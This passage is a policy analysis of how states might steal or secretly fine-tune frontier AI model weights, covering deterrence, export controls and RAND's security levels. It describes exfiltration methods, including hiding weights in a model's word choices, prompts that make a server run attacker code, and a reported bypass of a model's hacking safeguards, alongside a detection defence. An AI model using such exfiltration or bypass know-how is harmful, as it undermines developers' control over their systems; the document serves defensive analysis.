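A state with its own AI laboratory doesn't save most of that larger sum by stealing weights, because it will keep paying researchers and buying chips to build its next model. A state with no laboratory avoids the whole expense in principle, but it has fewer people who can adapt the stolen model and less hardware to run it on.

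For a state that is already competing in AI, stealing weights probably mainly saves time. The state gets a model now that it might otherwise have had in several months, and the value of the theft depends on how long it would have had to wait.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

The best public evidence of what a state would gain by stealing weights comes from comparing closed models with free open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

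"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

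The true lag may be longer. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it adds that some private testers may have run the open models through services that worsen their performance. If Epoch's figures needed the full correction, the lag would be between eight months and a year.

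Separate estimates exist for how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in cyber operations, one of the most likely uses of stolen weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its research. AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. A state that steals the weights gets the capability during that period.

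Delay greatly reduces the benefit of stealing a model. Suppose that a new closed model's lead over the best free model shrinks steadily to nothing in eight months. A thief that has the stolen copy working on the day of the model's release benefits from the whole lead. One that starts two months later has a smaller lead for a shorter time, and gets (6/8)², or 56%, of the total benefit. Starting after four months leaves 25%. Some gains last longer, such as secrets the thief uses the model to steal from other networks, but the lead that made the theft worthwhile disappears quickly.

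The training cost that a state avoids by stealing a model also falls over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued and chip prices stayed the same, matching a model that took $400 million of computing to train would take $200 million eight months later and $100 million after sixteen months.

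Detection during the theft can take advantage of this ageing. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who controls a server running the model and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. They argue that any detection scheme makes the attacker choose between getting caught and going slowly. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that their checks would stretch the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. In the eight-month example, a thief who waited 200 days would get about 3% of the benefit.

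Lineage detection has the opposite timing problem, because the penalty may come long after the benefits. The delay was about three years for the Russian officers indicted in 2020. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when developers should release their models, uses a discount rate of 35% a year, purely as an illustration. At that rate, a penalty of 12 that is three years away counts as only about 4.2 today. Even with *q* at 0.6, the expected penalty would then be about 2.5, less than the 4 units that public use is worth, so the state with valuable secret uses wouldn't bother to hide the model.

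### What a state can have without stealing

*V*ᵢ and *V*ₑ should measure only how much more the stolen model is worth to the state than its next best option. Besides training a good model itself, a state has at least three alternatives to theft, and a test for stolen weights doesn't detect any of them.

The simplest alternative to stealing weights is to download an open-weight model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that made Anthropic its money, both in coding and in agentic work, where the model carries out a series of steps by itself. Epoch AI also found, in an October 2026 report, that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users to build working attacks that need one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000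 each, so a state that wants attacks of this kind doesn't need to steal weights.

Distillation gets a state closer to the newest closed models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million exchanges a day. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. But according to The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, and it doesn't help with a model that only its developer can use.

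The third alternative is to steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned of it before publication wouldn't have gained a working model, as he would have by stealing weights, but his country could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards.

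Ideas are also easier to steal than weights. Some of the most important ones are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party, and the twenty experts RAND consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. But a stolen training method is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a state that has those, an idea may be more valuable than the weights.

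Commey combines the alternatives by giving each route to an adequate substitute a rate, the average number of times per year that it would succeed. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. In the illustrative calculations, a sophisticated adversary has a total rate of 0.95 a year, including theft, so it waits an average of 1/0.95 years, or just over a year.

Suppose the threat of punishment deterred theft completely. If theft had contributed 0.2 of the 0.95 (the split is invented), the average wait would rise from 1.05 years to 1.33, or by a little over three months. If theft had contributed 0.6, the wait would rise to nearly three years. Perfect deterrence of theft can therefore add very little delay for a state with several other good routes.

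Substitutes for stolen weights lower *V*ᵢ, which makes a state easier to deter, but they also reduce the benefit of deterring it. A state that gives up on theft because *q* is high may well turn to distillation instead, which is also a form of displacement, from one way of copying to another.

Theft matters most when a model is unreleased and well ahead of everything on the market. Epoch's index leaves such models out, and Epoch notes that leading laboratories don't always release their best ones. No open model comes close to such a model, and outsiders can't distil it, so *V*ᵢ is at its highest. A lineage test is also hardest for outsiders to verify in this case, because only the developer has the original.

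### Four kinds of state

Every term of the inequality varies from state to state. The table gives invented values for four types of state to show how differently the same improvement in testing can affect them.

| State | *p* | *V*ᵢ | *V*ₑ | *C* | *K* + *R* | What a higher *q* does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading rival | 0.4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | Never prevents theft; stops public use above 0.5 |
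| Middle power | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 | Deters theft above 0.1 |
| Heavily sanctioned state | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Never prevents theft; stops public use above 0.5 |
| Ally | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 20 | 2 | Nothing, because it wouldn't steal anyway |

**A leading rival**, in practice China, has excellent hackers and good models of its own. A theft gives it a lead of only a few months, but it has the engineers to make full use of that time. Its weakness is computing power. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, an article from the summer of 2025, describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies that couldn't get enough chips. That November, Goldman Sachs expected China's top firms to spend more than $70 billion on data centres and chips the following year, against about $490 billion in the United States, according to Semafor.

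A shortage of chips reduces the value of public use much more than the value of secret use, because serving millions of customers takes far more chips than serving a few thousand analysts. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad do little to change this. CNews' *Санкции США нипочем* (2025), a Russian account of reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese companies. Putting stolen weights on such machines would be a serious risk, since a foreign company owns the hardware and American officials can pressure that company. This is another reason for a rival to run a stolen model at home and on a small scale.

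The rival's *C* is uncertain, but one case suggests that it may be low. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which Zhipu disputed. About six months later, the company released GLM-4.5, which Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* called one of the world's most competitive models. The article argues against export controls, and Zhipu had $1.5 billion from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds to help it withstand the listing. Still, its later GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in Epoch's cyber comparison of October 2026. Threatening to list a company that is already listed achieves nothing, though freezing its property would still hurt it.

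**A middle power** might have a competent intelligence service and some data centres full of American chips, but no frontier developer. It is less likely than China to succeed in stealing weights, and it can already use open models and buy access to closed ones. It also has a great deal to lose, because it depends on the United States for much of its technology. The Biden administration planned a rule that would have sorted all countries into three groups with different access to American AI chips and closed models. Under a system like that, Washington could have punished a middle power by moving it down a group. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, according to CNews.

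In the table, a *q* of just over 0.1 is enough to deter the middle power, the only one of the four whose decision to steal depends on lineage detection. This result holds only if *V*ᵢ stays below 5. A middle power that feared losing access to American models altogether, or was preparing for a war, might value its own copy at much more than 5.

**A heavily sanctioned state** such as North Korea has little left to lose. Sanctions have already closed most legal routes to American chips and models, so both *C* and *R* are small, and a stolen model could be worth a lot to hackers who rob banks for the government. A shortage of hardware holds it back, because a frontier model needs many advanced chips, and smuggled ones are scarce and expensive.

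An open model may suit this state better than a stolen one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. If such a model is good enough for the state's purposes, *V*ᵢ could fall below 1.7, and secret use alone would no longer justify the theft. Otherwise, only security can stop the theft, and with the table's numbers its chance of success would have to fall to 0.1.

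**An ally** can usually get much of what it wants by asking, and it may have a contract with the developer or an agreement with the American government. Stealing the weights would mainly give it independence in case the United States later cut off its access. Getting caught would damage an intelligence relationship far more valuable than one model. That damage would come from the break-in itself, before there was any derivative model for lineage detection to identify.

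An accuser might also be reluctant to punish an ally in public, as the United States was with Pakistan in 1982. *q* could then be very low, but with these numbers a lower *q* makes no difference. An ally is more likely to misuse weights it holds legally than to steal them.

The state in the table with the best chance of stealing the weights is also one of the two that lineage detection can't deter. The numbers reflect a real link, because states skilled at theft tend to have large intelligence services and AI programmes, which have plenty of secret uses for a model.

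### What the state believes

A state's belief about *q* matters most when the state is near the threshold. The state with a *V*ᵢ of 2 stops stealing when it believes that *q* is above 0.19, whatever *q* actually is. A bluff might therefore work on it, but wouldn't if its *V*ᵢ were 10.

Detection seems less likely to deter theft merely by creating doubt if the state can learn more before it commits itself. Suppose that the state with a *V*ᵢ of 2 thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7. If it had to decide on public use immediately, it would use the average, 0.35. Public use would then be unprofitable, and the theft would have an expected loss of 0.7. But the state can steal the weights first, run the published tests on its own derivative, and watch how Washington treats another actor's derivative. If *q* is 0, it sells the model and gains the full 4. If *q* is 0.7, it keeps the model secret.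 The option of public use is then worth 2 on average, and the theft has an expected gain of 0.1: 0.4 × (2 + 2) − 1.5 = 0.1.

In this example, uncertainty encourages the theft. The effect is limited because the model would lose most of its value if the state waited a year. Some leaders also dislike uncertainty enough not to steal at all. But a clear, believable threat probably deters theft better than a vague one.

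A state can learn about the matching part of *q* from published research. It has much less information about attribution, because the methods are secret, and an intelligence service may be too confident that its own operations will stay hidden. The service may also underestimate *C*, or not care about it. If its officers get the credit for the model while exporters and AI companies suffer the sanctions, the service has good reason to commit a theft that is bad for the country. The threat then has to reach someone senior enough to overrule the service, as the threat of sanctions did in 2015.

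American policy has made *C* hard to estimate. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips out of the country. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that President Trump signalled the same day that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The two decisions are legally consistent, since a government can license some sales and prosecute unlicensed ones. But together they make it harder for an official in Beijing to guess how the United States would punish the theft of a model.

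## Secret fine-tuning of weights a state already holds

A state that already holds a model's weights can train them further without breaking into anything. In the inequality for theft, the chance of success is then close to 1, and the cost of the operation and the risk of being caught breaking in are close to zero. Better security at the developer doesn't change this, because the state already has the files. The state's only remaining concern is whether somebody finds out about the training and how they respond.

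Whether anyone has grounds to object to the fine-tuning depends on how the state got the weights. The developer may have published them under a licence that forbids some uses. A developer or its government may have supplied a controlled copy on conditions, for example that only the health ministry runs it. Or the state may hold its copy under an agreement with another state that limits further training. The last two arrangements are still mostly hypothetical, but there is a well-documented case involving openly released weights.

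### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, reports that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) built a military tool on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. They designed it to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

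The researchers had named Llama in their own June 2024 paper, so no one needed a lineage test to trace ChatBIT to it. Reuters reported on the paper about five months later. The researchers didn't say whether the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm its capabilities. The researchers claimed that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured performance.

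Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most training sets. Her comparison is a little unfair, since those trillions are for a model's initial training, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data. Cheung (2024) took ChatBIT more seriously in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, writing that it appeared to have succeeded in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support.

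Such a small dataset also makes the training easy to hide. Suppose that each record was 1,000 tokens long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through the data would take

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A single Nvidia H100 chip could do that fine-tuning in several hours. The American rule on overseas computing applies only above about 750 such chips, so nobody watching data centres would notice a job this small.

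Meta's terms allowed people to modify Llama but prohibited its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It also dismissed as outdated the version the researchers had used. It could do little more. It could not delete or disable files on a Chinese computer, and a lawsuit against a military academy in Beijing would have been unlikely to succeed. It also could not refuse the PLA the next version of Llama without refusing everyone, because anyone could download it. Tom's Hardware considered the ban nearly impossible to enforce on an open model.

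Within days of the Reuters report, Meta was letting American military contractors use Llama. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the Chinese researchers had put it to more or less the same use without permission. Meta was now in effect objecting to who used Llama rather than to military use itself, which made its terms look less like a general standard that other governments might help uphold.

The researchers seem to have expected no penalty, and there is no sign they suffered one. If outsiders had obtained ChatBIT and matched it to Llama, they would have learned only that somebody had fine-tuned a model that anyone was free to fine-tune. ChatBIT's military purpose was the evidence of a breach, and the researchers had described that purpose themselves.

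Other papers of the time described uses that Meta's terms prohibited or that its critics feared. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, an aircraft maker that the United States links to the PLA, used Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described Llama's use in "intelligence policing". All of these uses became known because academics want to publish. An operational unit has no such motive, so the published cases probably understate military use and may not be typical of it.

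RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, still used ChatBIT as its example in July 2025 when it argued that international forums on AI were neglecting the military use of open models. But the PLA has less and less need for an American model. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under an MIT licence, a standard software licence with almost no limits on use. American government evaluators judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. A licence that forbids military use has little effect when a better free model is available without that restriction. A Chinese military laboratory could build a successor to ChatBIT from GLM-5.2 without breaking anybody's terms, and so could a laboratory in any other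 country.

### Checking the file

A government that wants to run a closed American model on its own secret networks needs a copy of the weights, and the US government may become more willing to supply one. Miller & Chevalier (2026) note that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology, including models, to every country that joins an American "AI alliance". The United States could do this largely through hosted services, but some governments will ask for the weights.

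A supplier and a customer state could record a cryptographic hash of the weights at handover. If inspectors compute the same hash a year later, they know that the file in front of them is unchanged, but they learn nothing about other copies. The state could have copied the file on the first day and fine-tuned the copy in another building.

Nuclear inspectors can look for diverted uranium as a shortfall in a state's declared stock, but copying a file of model weights leaves no shortfall.

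Unchanged weights don't prove that the state is keeping to the permitted uses, either. An army can get substantial help from an unmodified model by giving it military documents and detailed instructions.

A lineage test becomes useful once investigators obtain a second model, such as a system under another name in the defence ministry, a copy on a captured drone or a product from a state-owned company. Its hash will differ from the supplied file's, as any unrelated model's would, but a lineage test can show whether it descends from the supplied weights. If it does, examiners can subtract one set of weights from the other. Simple compression rounds each weight by no more than a small fixed amount, so larger differences suggest further training or merging.

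How much this proves depends on what the state promised.

| How the state got the weights | What the terms are likely to forbid | What a match with a changed copy shows | What the other side can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release under a licence | Some uses | Very little, since anyone may modify the model | Nothing, unless it stops publishing models |
| Copy supplied on conditions | Some uses, perhaps some training | Someone modified the supplied model, perhaps for a permitted purpose | Updates, support and newer models |
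| Agreement between states | Further training beyond a limit | Strong evidence of a breach if the agreement bans all training | Newer models, or its own compliance |

A complete ban on further training is the easiest rule to enforce with a lineage test, because any modified copy is a violation. If the terms allow training for hospitals but not for the army, examiners have to work out what the training was for. They might ask the model about radar jamming, or infer the purpose from where they found it. A limit on the amount of training is even harder to enforce, since a small change in the weights can come from either a short run or a long one.

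In other ways, a breach of this kind is easier to prove than a theft. Both sides hold the original and have agreed on its hash, so the accused state can't plausibly claim that the supplier fabricated the model used for comparison. A separate mark in each customer's copy could also show whose copy the derivative came from. The state might still claim that a thief took its copy and did the training, but the supplier could address this in advance by making each customer responsible for its copy, no matter who modifies it.

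None of this helps if the second model stays hidden. A state that fine-tunes its copy for its own intelligence analysts falls well within the internal-use gap, as would a thief who used stolen weights the same way.

### American export control of weights

A government can add legal force to a supplier's conditions by requiring a licence to export the weights. The Biden administration introduced the first American export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't believe that any existing model met the criteria but expected some to do so soon. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally refuse one for destinations outside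 a group of close allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the number of those allies at eighteen.

BIS counted fine-tuning operations towards the threshold, and it placed weights fine-tuned or compressed abroad under American jurisdiction if the work used certain chips or equipment subject to American controls. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models built on them if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. By the estimate above, ChatBIT's fine-tuning used about a millionth of that limit.

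A lineage test could have helped enforce these provisions by checking a company's claim that its closed model started from published weights, but it couldn't have counted the operations that came afterwards. And because the rule controlled exports and transfers, not training itself, only licence conditions could have limited what a lawful recipient did with its copy.

The rule never had a chance to work, because the Trump administration announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) was only a press release, and BIS stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the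 press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, advised that the decision made no difference to companies already following the older rules.

A month after that decision, the Commerce Department used a different kind of control on two models. A letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Someone had reportedly bypassed the safeguards that kept users from Fable's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It couldn't separate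 foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

The letter went further than the 2025 rule by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in three published opinions since 2009, and that a bill to give BIS this power was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down.

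The control on weights ended on 19 November 2026, when a rule on overseas computing took effect and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the control and its extension to foreign-made weights among the parts removed. The announcement by BIS (2026) discussed only chips and servers, not weights.

The United States therefore has no standing export control written for model weights. The Commerce Department claims it can impose controls on a particular company by letter, as it did in June, though a court could still limit that power. Such a letter can stop the next delivery, but it can't recover or disable a copy a foreign state already has.

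### Withholding the next model

Threatening to stop the next delivery may still be more useful than threatening sanctions. It can be done quickly, and in June 2026 the whole process took an afternoon. A supplier doesn't need a court, a list of designated companies or its allies' agreement. It doesn't need proof either, since it can decline to renew a contract on an informant's word.

But the June cut-off worked because customers were using models on Anthropic's servers. If a foreign ministry had been running Fable on its own machines, the model would have kept working. The ministry would have lost only further help from the supplier, such as newer models, fixes, and engineering support. A threat to withhold this help is effective only to the extent that the state needs it.

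Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that secret fine-tuning has a 10% chance of surfacing, a lineage test then gives a convincing match 95% of the time, investigators tie it to the customer 90% of the time, and the supplier cuts the customer off 80% of the time. The overall chance of a cut-off is

0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07

which is about twice the figure for a thief who uses the model in secret, because both tying the copy to a state and responding are easier. Future supply would still have to be worth about fifteen times the gain from fine-tuning.

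The threat becomes much stronger if the supplier will act on an informant's word or an intercepted message, without waiting for a model to test. If such evidence gives the supplier a 25% chance of learning about a breach, and it still cuts the customer off in 80% of the cases it learns about, the chance of a cut-off is 20%. Future supply then has to be worth only five times the gain from the breach to deter the customer.

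Now take a state that would gain 1.5 units by secretly training its copy.

| The state's position | Value of future supply | Expected loss at a 20% chance of cut-off | Does it train in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a better model from the supplier | 10 | 2 | No |
| It wants one, but expects a 40% chance of losing supply whatever it does | 6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| It already has all it needs | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |

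The state that wants a better model doesn't train its copy, but mostly for reasons other than the lineage test. If it faced only the 7% chance of discovery and a cut-off that depends on a test, its expected loss would be 0.7 units, and it would train the copy. The state that has all it needs would train its copy even if discovery and a cut-off were certain, because it would gain 1.5 units and lose only 1.

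A state that wants exactly one more model moves from the top row to the bottom row when that model arrives. Until then it has good reason to comply, and it may lose little by waiting, because the new model will probably be better to fine-tune. The threat then delays the breach and may make it worse. A supplier can avoid this only if it always has another model coming that the customer wants, which is plausible while models improve every few months.

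How much the customer values its American supply depends on the free alternatives. In July 2026, the American government's evaluators judged GLM-5.2 about as good overall as an American model released some six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. A customer that loses its American supply therefore falls back by months rather than years. The delay would matter most if the customer used the model to defend its networks against attackers who had newer ones.

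The middle row of the table describes a drawback of using the threat carelessly. In June 2026 foreign customers lost access because of a fault in Fable's safeguards, not because of anything they had done. A government that expects to lose access at random has less to gain by keeping its promises. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would damage the American AI companies as well as the economies building on their models.

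Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Few countries could afford to train their own frontier model, since the cost of training the most advanced ones has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. But a country can download an open-weight model instead of building its own, so a supplier's leverage over its customers could fade faster than America's did with GPS.

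A powerful customer may also refuse to accept the conditions. When Anthropic tried to bar the American government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully automated killing, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq reports that the government also proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys without restriction. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Smaller governments couldn't put that kind of pressure on an American developer, and they are the most likely to need its next model.

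## Preventing theft and denying the thief the use of the weights

Better security is the most direct way to keep a state from getting more weights, though it can't stop the state from retraining weights it already holds. In the earlier example of a state with valuable secret uses for a stolen model, no lineage test prevented the theft, but cutting its chance of success from 40% to below 15% did. Security also works when deterrence fails, because a government that expects to succeed and attempts the theft won't get the weights if the defences hold.

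If the defences fail, a victim can still hope that the thief lacks the computers to make much use of what it took.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The most detailed public guide to protecting weights comes from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and sorted 38 methods of stealing weights into nine categories.

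| Category | An example from the list |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access controls | Using a backdoor that someone built into the login system |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
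| Attacks specific to AI | Sending the model a prompt that makes its server run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reading the stray signals that computers give off |
| Physical access | Leaving a small device in the building, or breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | Tampering with a supplier's equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing staff, or placing a spy among the job applicants |

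RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though usually to steal something other than AI models. Some methods are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The length of the list matters because a thief needs only one method to work. Heavy spending on stopping hackers gives a developer little protection against a spy on its staff. If a state tries one method from each of the nine categories, and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. That is still too high to deter the state in the example.

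The experts also scored how feasible each method would be for attackers at five levels of skill, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. They judged that eight methods were probably out of reach for anyone less skilled than a capable intelligence agency. They agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and much less about states. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since many of the national security specialists said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is another reason to treat the lack of confirmed weight thefts as weak evidence that none have happened.

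### Five levels of security

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC) and pairs each OC level with a security level (SL). A developer has reached SL3, for example, if it can probably stop an attacker at OC3. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 (OC1) | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, regular software updates |
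| SL2 (OC2) | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 (OC3) | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 (OC4) | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
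| SL5 (OC5) | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The two highest levels, OC4 and OC5, describe individual operations, so the same country can attack at either level. An institution at OC4 can run more than 100 such operations a year, while even the most capable states mount only a handful at OC5. China could therefore use OC4 operations against most American companies and an OC5 operation against the one whose model it wants most. SL4 security might protect a developer until it trained a model exceptional enough to draw an OC5 attack.

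At SL3, the main task is to reduce what any one insider can do. For example, a researcher might be able to send an experiment to the server that holds the weights and get the results back, but have no command for copying the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought developers had to cut the number of people with authorised access to a few dozen at most. Others called this unnecessary or impractical.

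At SL4, developers assume that the attacker knows many unreported software flaws, so they have to build the most important protections into hardware. One of these is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip. An intruder who copies the file without the key can't use it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as a next step, but the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

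RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It would require new kinds of hardware and probably help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years. The hardest part is protecting the weights while selling online access to the model, which requires a system connected to the internet. RAND didn't think anyone could defend such a system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products.

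These levels are based on expert judgement rather than testing, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### After 2024

Developers have since tightened their security, but there is little public evidence that any of them could stop a top-priority operation by a major state. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures were aimed mainly at skilled non-state attackers, so they are closer to SL3 than to SL4.

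In 2025 Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom worked at Anthropic, presented their method of checking a model's answers as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and to prepare for SL5. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had designed its security programme to protect against threats ranging from insiders and criminals to nation states. This statement describes the programme's purpose but doesn't establish how well it would hold up against a state that made OpenAI's weights a priority.

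Outside assessments, including the research on AI data centres cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, are less reassuring. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that AI developers face states with capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match". He was arguing for more government help, but RAND had reached a similar view about SL5 two years earlier.

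The standard also rises as attackers improve, because RAND defines each level by the attacker it stops. The AI-driven intrusion in Taiwan in July 2026 suggests that a small group can now do work that once took a larger team. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 could therefore fall below it without changing anything. AI also helps defenders, for example by finding flaws in their software before an attacker does, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

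### Checking what leaves the server

Weights are hard to steal partly because of their size. A frontier model's files can run to terabytes, so a developer can slow a theft by capping how much data leaves the servers that hold them. If the users of a research server need only one gigabyte of results a day, a cap at that level means that stealing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them an excellent defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and greatly disrupt that work.

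A cap on outbound data is least useful on a server that handles public requests, because the cap has to be high enough to let customers' traffic through. That traffic can reach hundreds of gigabytes a day, and an intruder who controls the server can hide the weights in it.

Suppose the model is writing a sentence in which either "big" or "large" would fit. The intruder's software could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account would read the digits and, after a very large number of answers, assemble the file. The answers would look normal, so a filter that searches for strange text would miss them.

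Rinberg and colleagues designed a defence that relies on how language models use chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number. The software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, it should make almost exactly the same choices again.

1. A secure log records every question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
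2. A separate server, which holds a trusted copy of the model, draws a random sample of the answers. The intruder can't predict which ones it will check.
3. This server reads each question and answer in one pass and computes the probabilities that the model would have assigned at every position.
4. It uses the recorded seed to work out which token the model should have picked at each position. It then estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick the token that was actually sent.
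5. It flags the improbable tokens, and the security team investigates if there are too many.

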